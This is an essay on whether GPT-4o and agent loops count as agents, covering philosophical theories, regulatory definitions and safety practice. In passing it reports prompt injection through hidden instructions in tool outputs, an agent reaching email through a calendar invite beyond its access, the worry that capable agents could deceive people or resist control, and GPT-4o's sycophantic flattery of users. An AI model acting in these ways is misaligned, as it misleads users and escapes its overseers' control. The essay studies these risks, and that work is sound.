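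Even this verdict is uncertain. Van Lier discusses "self-driving laboratories", in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and runs them on robots. One can call this autonomy, because no researcher directs the steps, or a higher level of automation, because people set the methods in advance. Van Lier doesn't choose between these descriptions, and the flight loop can also be described either way.

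The later paper with Muñoz-Gil offers a firmer threshold. An agent's actions and goals must depend on three factors, and must change them in turn:

- its accessible history, meaning what this particular individual has learned and achieved
- its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways it can interact with its environment, which it can extend
- its external environment

The agent must also be able to develop goals beyond those it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may begin trying to crack open everything else it finds.

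Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately avoid requiring life or consciousness. As a result, they disagree with Barandiaran and Almendros about the bacterium. Single-celled organisms regulate themselves, but their reactions seem to be typical of their kind rather than learned individually, so they fall short of Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil applied the model to two real systems. One was Coscientist, in which GPT-4 controlled four modules: web search, a reader for technical documents, a program runner and laboratory equipment. Given the name of a chemical reaction, Coscientist could look up the conditions, calculate quantities, learn to operate a heater-shaker and run the experiment. The researchers judged Coscientist to be more like a tool than an agent because its modules are fixed and its memory resets after each experiment.

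The other system was a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on ChatGPT. Each character stored its experiences, summarised them from time to time and planned its day. Prompted to organise a Valentine's party, one character invited nine others, three of whom invited more. Some of the invited characters accepted and changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents within the simulation, although the researchers who built them do not claim this.

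The flight loop is much more like Coscientist. It keeps no record between runs, it has three functions, and its only goal is the traveller's. It doesn't meet the conditions, and neither does GPT-4o on its own, which has no functions. But a loop with a better scaffold might. If it remembered which routes had caused trouble, wrote itself a function for checking strike announcements, and began warning travellers before they asked, it would meet most of the conditions, even though GPT-4o itself had not changed.

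### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, thinks AI systems are agents but are not intelligent. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his talks, he argues that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning, so successful agency no longer depends on intelligence. He would rather ask what kind of agents they are than whether they "really" think.

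This relies on a very broad idea of agency. In a 2004 paper that van Lier quotes, Floridi and Sanders define an agent as a system within an environment that "initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on it". They accept that this definition makes both a person and an earthquake agents. Van Lier objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause" or "force", and that every artificial system qualifies.

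GPT-4o may fit the definition less well than van Lier suggests. Floridi and Sanders contrast an agent with a "patient", a system that, at least at first, is acted on or responds to something else. Bare GPT-4o does nothing until it receives a request, so it is a patient in relation to the user, though it could be an agent in relation to a reader who changes their plans because of its answer. The flight loop is a patient in relation to the traveller and an agent in relation to the booking.

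Van Lier also doubts that anyone has removed intelligence from the process. A person writes the prompt, judges ChatGPT's reply and asks for corrections, so the text comes from a "collaborative agent" made up of a person and a model. Van Lier takes this idea from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applied it to automated cars and weapons under human supervision. The idea fits ChatGPT with GPT-4o better than it fits the flight loop, where the traveller types one sentence and perhaps approves a payment. Floridi's description becomes more plausible as people do less of the work.

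### The case against thresholds

*Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) argues that philosophers should stop looking for a sharp line between agents and everything else. Many philosophers use adult humans as the standard and so deny that software can be an agent. Technologists tend to make the opposite mistake and deny that human agency is anything special. As a result, neither group examines what the systems do.

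Symons and Abumusab call some AI systems "social agents" because they respond to social norms and intervene in people's social lives, but this doesn't give them human abilities or moral standing. One example is CarynAI, a chatbot version of a Snapchat influencer, who sold it as a "virtual girlfriend" for $1 a minute. It had around 1,000 customers in May 2023, and its effects on their other relationships don't depend on whether it has real intentions. On this social dimension, ChatGPT with GPT-4o plausibly has more agency than the flight loop, even though it can't change a booking.

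Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree that the human standard is wrong but want to keep a threshold, because calling something an agent changes how we treat it. Their example is a cat that likes pushing things off tables, whose owner learns to stop leaving mugs out. But the owner would also move the mugs if a robot vacuum kept knocking them over, so the precaution depends on the behaviour, not on whether the thing is called an agent.

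Their better argument rests on the difference between relying on a machine and trusting an agent with responsibility. If we trust a system, we may stop checking its work, and it seems important to know what justifies that. However, trust also comes in degrees. A manager may let a new employee spend $60 without approval, but not $60,000.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go further than Symons and Abumusab. They argue that agency emerges from social interactions rather than being located in a system, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal context. Barandiaran and Almendros think a system's structure and how it works, not social convention, must settle what it is.

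### Is there one stable agent?

Perrier and Bennett argue that before we ask about a system's goals, we have to be able to pick it out and recognise it later, or we can't call it an agent. They set four necessary conditions. An agent must be identifiable, continuous within a session, persistent across sessions, and consistent in its descriptions and actions.

They argue that language models undermine all four conditions. A model keeps no state between calls, samples its output at random, can produce very different output after small changes in wording, and receives everything as text. Bare GPT-4o involves only one request and one reply, and nothing in them separates the supposed agent from the model, the prompt or the situation the prompt describes.

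A scaffold helps, but its memory is just more text in the next prompt. If two flight loops used the same model and shared part of their records, it would be unclear whether they were two agents or one. Perrier and Bennett think developers can reduce these problems but not remove them without losing the flexibility that makes language models useful.

In a later paper, Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, turned the conditions into measurements. To measure identifiability, a tester sets up the same agent N times and asks each copy who it is:

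identifiability = max over r of (number of answers within distance δ of r) / N

Here r is one of the expected answers, and δ is how far an answer may differ from it. The other scores cover whether the agent remembers facts within a session, gives equivalent answers to reworded questions, stays the same across sessions, and returns to its original identity after a disturbance.

Five experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o. Identifiability was zero in all five. Consistency was perfect in four, continuity and persistence in three each, and recovery in one. Every other score was zero.

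Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that a less strict measure might find some identity where theirs found none. Their planning tests also weaken the case for linking identity to action. Given tools, the agents planned well even when they couldn't reliably state their own name and role. In another test, agents with and without a memory-retrieval system both had perfect persistence, but those without it made better plans. These results don't show that a system with an unstable identity can't act, though the instability is a good reason to distrust it.

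Perrier and Bennett recognise that people and companies change too, but reply that a person persists however others describe them, and that a corporation persists because of stable legal practices. The corporation example is awkward for their case, because if legal practices can make a corporation persist, an operator could presumably do something similar for the flight loop by giving it one login, one activity log and one registered owner. Chai and Railton think the law could treat AI agents in much the same way as corporations, which have no unified mind yet can outlive their members, pursue goals and pay fines.

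### Purposes set from outside

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, makes a more general version of the objection that the traveller supplied the goal. Rehak argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, but AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, so they are complex tools. The randomness in ChatGPT's replies doesn't make it independent, because developers chose to include it. For Rehak, agency also requires an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility.

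Employees pose a problem for the argument about intentions. A human travel agent changes a customer's flight because the customer asked and an employer told the agent to serve customers. The travel agent still acts, even though both purposes came from other people.

One could reply that the travel agent took the job for their own reasons, such as the salary, and could refuse or resign, whereas GPT-4o's refusals are products of training. That difference is real, but it shifts the argument from where the assigned purpose came from to whether the system has other purposes to weigh against it.

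Animals pose a different problem for Rehak's argument, since no animal chose to feel hunger or fear. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". A defender of Rehak's argument could answer that evolution isn't a person and has no purposes to impose. But breeders do have purposes, and the sheepdogs they bred for herding are still agents when they herd.

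Barandiaran and Almendros have a better way to distinguish the dog from the flight loop. Food and safety are good for the dog, whatever its breeder wanted, because it has a life to maintain. Their argument depends on what is at stake for the system, so the sheepdog is not a counterexample to it.

Chai and Railton treat outside purposes as a limitation of current AI agents, not as a reason to deny that they are agents. People mostly set the final goals and the systems are free to form subgoals and plans, whereas humans and other animals can also change their final goals. The flight loop has this limitation, since it replaced the 9:40 with the 11:15 but never reconsidered whether the traveller should fly. Franklin and Graesser likewise allow that a person may have designed an agent's "own agenda". So the simple argument fails, although it is true that GPT-4o in the loop chooses means and doesn't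 revise ends.

### Agency as a process

Chai and Railton use "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. They list seven capacities that make up the process to varying degrees:

1. representing the environment, the system's own state and its options
2. having goals and directing resources towards them
3. estimating how valuable each option is likely to be
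4. choosing and starting an action
5. planning a sequence of actions and monitoring progress
6. learning from differences between what it expected and what happened
7. doing all this more or less without outside control

A sponge larva scores low on this list. It can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan.

Under this distinction, something can be an agent even when it isn't exercising agency. A sleeping travel agent is still an agent, and the flight loop can be one while it waits for a traveller. The common complaint that GPT-4o does nothing between requests therefore doesn't rule out the loop as an agent. But bare GPT-4o lacks the architecture for agency as well as the occasion to exercise it, because another call produces only another reply.

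Chai and Railton draw a similar line between early versions of ChatGPT, which only reacted to prompts, and agents built on GPT-4. If someone asked such an agent for a cinema ticket, it could check schedules and reviews, consider the person's tastes and buy the ticket without separate instructions for each step.

### What a scaffold could supply

If the flight loop meets a condition that bare GPT-4o doesn't, the scaffold must be the reason. Developers could build scaffolds that do much more than provide three booking functions.

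| Condition | What a scaffold could add | What would still be missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and intentions | Stored facts, standing instructions and a plan that lasts between calls | Whether states inside the model cause its choices in the right way |
| Individuality | Automatic restarts and a way to earn its running costs | The ability to produce its own parts |
| Norms of its own | Checks that find errors without a person asking | Anything that is good or bad for the system itself |
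| Being the source of interaction | Tools, a schedule and alerts that start new runs | Very little after somebody first switches it on |
| History, repertoire and new goals | Lasting memory, the ability to write functions and a procedure for setting goals | Perhaps nothing |
| Stable identity | One login, one log and a fixed description | Reliably equivalent answers to reworded questions |
| Conscious decision | Nothing known | Any evidence of experience |

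The loop that pays for its own servers is the hardest case. It would have to keep earning to keep running, so a lost booking would be bad for it in roughly the way that lost food is bad for a bacterium. The outside-purposes argument, that this norm is artificial because a developer wrote the rule about paying for servers, works no better here than it did against the sheepdog. A stronger objection is that the bacterium's activity makes and repairs the bacterium itself, while the loop only pays other people to maintain its machines.

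Conscious decision is different from the other conditions because nobody knows what a developer would have to build to meet it. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, though they add that very little is understood about what produces experiences. If agency requires a conscious decision, as Rehak holds, more memory and better tools wouldn't be enough to make GPT-4o an agent.

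## Using the label in regulation and safety work

Officials have to write rules for AI agents before philosophers agree on what agency is. The officials' definitions leave out consciousness and self-maintenance, and mostly depend on whether a system chooses steps and carries them out. GPT-4o in an agent loop probably meets all the definitions below, and bare GPT-4o meets none of them. ChatGPT with GPT-4o can be classified as an agent under Singapore's definition but only as a chatbot under Washington's.

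### Official definitions

The OECD's February 2026 working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares existing definitions, and a post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, summarises the findings. In that summary, AI agents "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it for long periods with little supervision.

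In these terms, the flight loop is an AI agent but not agentic AI, because it contains only one agent. Inria (2026), a French research institute, also lists collaboration between agents as a main characteristic of agentic AI. This usage can mislead anyone who reads "agentic" as the adjective for "agent", as Chan and colleagues do.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't define "agent". Article 3(1) defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify, because it follows a rule that people wrote in advance, which isn't inference.

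According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, this definition and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model together cover agents, which therefore need no category of their own. The Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when somebody adds other parts, such as an interface. EU law therefore classifies bare GPT-4o as a model and the other two configurations as systems.

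The European Commission also describes informally what people mean by an agent. An agent, in this description, must process input from its environment and execute actions that may affect that environment, for example by "issuing function calls". The example is awkward, because GPT-4o issues a function call whenever it returns a tool call, even if no software runs it. GPT-4o could then count as an agent when a single request includes a list of functions, but would not when it has no tools.

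The American definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked companies and researchers for advice. Under this definition, an agent system has at least one generative model, plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". NIST asked only about systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots and document-retrieval systems unless someone has set them up to act autonomously.

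Another NIST project uses a vaguer definition. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), describes agents as systems that can decide and act autonomously, with limited human supervision, "to achieve complex goals". Moving one flight is hardly a complex goal, so an official could reasonably exclude GPT-4o in a booking loop. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains. US agencies may therefore call GPT-4o in a booking loop a "super intelligence agent", regardless of how well it works.

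Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, knew of no other formal framework dedicated to the subject. They quote its statement that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but that common features are some independent planning and action over multiple steps to achieve a user's goal. The framework's examples of actions include searching the web.

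| Definition | Bare GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | GPT-4o in an agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: acts with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed | No | Yes, if a search counts as acting | Yes |
| European Commission's informal description: executes actions that may affect its environment | No | Arguably, when it calls a search tool | Yes |
| NIST's request: model and scaffold with tools, making lasting changes outside the system | No | Probably not | Yes |
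| Singapore: plans and acts over multiple steps | No | Yes, when it plans several searches | Yes |

These are only the likely classifications, because none of these bodies has ruled on GPT-4o. Their consequences also differ, since the OECD's paper is descriptive, while NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) is meant to produce voluntary guidelines.

The AI Act is binding, but most of its duties don't depend on whether a system is an agent. The European Commission lists a ban on harmful manipulation, transparency rules for systems that talk to people or generate content, and stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028. A GPT-4o chatbot that only ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system that runs the model in a loop to change leisure flights normally wouldn't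 be, even though it takes actions and the chatbot doesn't.

Agency matters when officials decide whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", since the model's autonomy and access to tools can be decisive. Providers of such models also have to consider agentic use when they manage risks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several laws besides the AI Act that can bind an agent's provider at the same time, including data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive.

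### What changes for an agent

If an airline accepts that the flight loop is an agent, it should test the loop for failures that a chatbot can't have. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic (2026) writes that a manipulated agent takes a bad action, whereas a chatbot would only produce a bad answer. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page or a tool's output, so each added tool gives the attacker another place to hide them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption.

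Some failures happen without an attacker. Anthropic describes a user who asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes everything in both groups. The agent has permission to delete them, and nothing has malfunctioned. Testers of the flight loop could try a similar case, in which a traveller with two Thursday bookings asks it to move "my Thursday flight".

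The next change concerns permissions. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn against giving agents a person's own password. If the traveller does this, the airline's records will show that the traveller changed the booking, even if the loop did it. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates it. The flight loop could get a credential that works for an hour, for one booking, with a limit of $60.

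NIST followed this post in October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update, they include keeping access minimal, temporary and revocable, and recording an agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter. They also separate an agent's permissions from its choice of actions. Under that principle, the loop's spending limit should hold even if GPT-4o outputs a request for a $600 ticket.

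Fisher and Galluzzo warn against relying too heavily on human approval as a safeguard. An agent that asks too often can train its user to click "allow" without thinking. Attackers already exploit a similar weakness by sending someone login notifications until the person approves one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but it makes a fair point that people might as well do a task themselves if they must approve every action. An agent should probably ask for approval before making a payment, but not before running a search.

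In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose regulating the controls that users see. After studying 22 agentic systems, they distinguish interruption, which stops the agent, from takeover, which lets the user continue the work. A stop button is harder to design than it looks. If the traveller presses it just after the airline accepts the new booking, the software could stop at once, finish the step or try to reverse it. Stopping at once might leave the traveller with a changed flight and no confirmation. Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with features that developers have little commercial reason to provide.

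All these measures address what a system can do, so the label is only a quick way to identify systems that may need them. For example, a hard-coded booking workflow needs a spending limit and a log just as much as the loop does.

### Who writes the definition

The label is a useful shortcut only if people apply it consistently. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that industry is setting the initial definitions of an agent. It compares leading firms' definitions on seven features, including memory, planning and learning. Autonomy is the only feature that appears in every definition, and the firms disagree about what it means. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, whereas the consulting firm McKinsey suggests that a model that writes a sonnet on request is a rudimentary agent.

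CSIS is mainly worried about military procurement. If a tender asks only for "agentic capabilities", a chatbot and a highly autonomous system can both meet it. Sellers also have reasons to mislabel their systems. They can charge more for basic automation by calling it an agent, or avoid scrutiny of a powerful system by calling it an assistant.

Industry has influence, but the process looks less one-sided than this suggests. When NIST asked for advice, Anthropic proposed defining agents as systems that determine what actions to take and then take them on behalf of a user. Anthropic also called the lack of a settled definition "in some ways" a healthy sign of experimentation. But NIST had published its own description two months before Anthropic replied. That description does resemble developers' definitions, since it requires a generative model and a scaffold with tools.

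In place of a definition, CSIS proposes six questions about a system's capabilities and its place in an organisation. An airline could answer them for the flight loop like this:

| Question | Answer for the flight loop |
|---|---|
| Where is it in the workflow? | It proposes a new flight and also makes the change |
| What can it start without approval? | Searches and free changes, but not payments |
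| Whom does it work with? | One traveller, and no other agents |
| Who is responsible when it acts? | The airline for running it, and the developer for the scaffold |
| Which earlier decisions shape its output? | The choice of three functions, and what the scaffold drops from a long record |
| Which human routines does it disrupt? | Clerks no longer see each change before it happens |

These answers are much more useful to a buyer than "it's an agent". The last one concerns people who never use the software, so a purely technical test could easily miss it. CSIS recommends requiring sellers to supply such information and matching tests to it. Highly autonomous systems that interact with critical networks would get rigorous exercises, and advisory tools would get lighter evaluation.

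The proposal still leaves the definition problem unsolved, because it applies to systems that somebody has labelled agentic or that have "agent-like features", and an official has to decide which systems those are. It would be safer to apply the questions to any software that can change a record or spend money. CSIS bases the questions on a relational theory of agency, much like Timaite and Castelle's, but an airline can use them without accepting that theory.

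### Two ways to get it wrong

Calling a non-agent an agent can inflate a product's value and move blame away from people. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this. When Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called the claim "a remarkable submission", and in 2024 ordered the airline to pay.

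Some critics conclude that AI agency is a myth that hides the people who build these systems, including badly paid workers who label data. Chan and colleagues share the concern but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if we rule out in advance that software can have agency, we will fail to notice when we hand our own agency over to it. They also argue that recognising agency in a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility" onto that system. They compare this to employment, where an employee is clearly an agent but the employer can still be liable for negligent hiring if the employee causes harm.

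This reply works against Air Canada's argument, which would have failed even if the chatbot had been an agent, but it doesn't settle which people are responsible. Suppose the flight loop books the 6:15 for a traveller who hates early starts. The traveller may have forgotten to mention this, the scaffold may have cut the remark from a long record, or the remark may have reached GPT-4o without affecting its output. A log can show which of these happened, which is a good reason to require one. Chan and colleagues add that individual blame isn't enough, because economic incentives and company culture also push developers to release systems too early.

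Calling an agent a tool is the opposite mistake, and it can mean that nobody checks the agent's actions. If the airline buys the flight loop as a "booking assistant", its staff may review the quality of the answers but never check what the credentials allow. Anthropic argues that existing security rules have a similar gap. NIST's guidance on incidents focuses on events "without lawful authority", such as break-ins, so it is poorly suited to cases where an agent uses valid credentials to do something its user never intended. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent without email access that sends a message by editing a calendar invitation.

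Mistaking an agent for a chatbot is usually worse than the reverse. If the airline treats the loop as a chatbot, it may discover the error only after hundreds of travellers have lost their seats, whereas treating a chatbot as an agent wastes some money on tests and may lead the airline to overpay for the product. An organisation that can't decide how to classify a system should therefore check its permissions first and assume that anything with write access can act.

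### A powerful system that isn't an agent

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and one prominent proposal in the field depends on the label "agent". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that very capable agents could deceive people or resist control to achieve their goals. They want developers to build a "Scientist AI" instead. Boddy and Joseph describe it as a non-agentic system that explains the world from observations and never acts to please humans or fulfil ideals.

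The Scientist AI design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both express uncertainty as probabilities, so if three theories explain a drug's side effects, the answer should reflect all three, not just the most convincing one. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can affect the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances and remove the goals.

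It could also supervise agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and other software would block the action if:

P(harm | action, situation) > θ

Here θ is the highest risk that people accept. If the airline set θ at 1% and the estimated risk of a proposed booking change was 3%, the change wouldn't go through.

Even this supervisor is an agent by Russell and Norvig's broad definition. The safety argument depends on a narrower claim, that the model has no aims of its own that could bias its answers. A supervisor that had such aims could misreport the risks to achieve them.

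Bare GPT-4o has few affordances, but it isn't a Scientist AI, because OpenAI trained it partly on human ratings. That training rewards pleasing people, which Bengio and colleagues want to avoid. Pure prediction can also be unsafe. Chan and colleagues point out that some predictive algorithms, depending on how developers train them, can learn to shift users' interests instead of predicting them better. A Scientist AI's forecast that the 9:40 will sell out could make travellers rush to book it. If its training rewarded forecasts that came true in this way, it might learn to make forecasts that cause the events they predict.

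As with Karnofsky's tool AI, anyone could make a Scientist AI part of an agent by having other software execute its answers. The proposal can't solve this misuse problem by itself, but a model with no reason to work against its users would still be an improvement.

The harder problem for developers would be proving that a system more capable than any person has no goals. Existing tests work on small grids or depend heavily on which goals the researcher considers. Boddy and Joseph expect people to keep building agents anyway, so they would rather measure and limit agency than eliminate it. They suggest mandatory tests before release, lower limits in sensitive industries, insurance premiums that rise with agency, and an absolute ceiling on agency. All of these require a reliable measure of agency, and Boddy and Joseph haven't yet tested theirs.

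### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. One user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had praised their decision to stop taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It traced the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

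Results from OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release. It later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

The update gave ChatGPT no new way to act. It couldn't cancel a prescription or send an angry message, and it could cause harm only if a user believed a reply and acted on it. Under NIST's description, which is based on lasting changes outside the system, ChatGPT was still a chatbot. Yet about 500 million people were using it each week. If bad encouragement had led one in a million of them to do something dangerous, that would have been 500 people a week.

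Broadening the definitions to count a system as an agent because it influences so many people wouldn't have led OpenAI to the right test. Checks for stolen credentials, hidden instructions and unapproved payments would have missed the flattery. OpenAI needed to test how the model responds when a user is wrong, upset or unwell, and that test is just as necessary for a chatbot.

A risk assessment has to consider what the system can do directly, how many people use it, how vulnerable they are, how much they trust its answers, and whether anyone can undo the damage. The flight loop, with its three functions and $60 limit, is an agent under every definition in the table above, but it could do far less harm than that version of ChatGPT.
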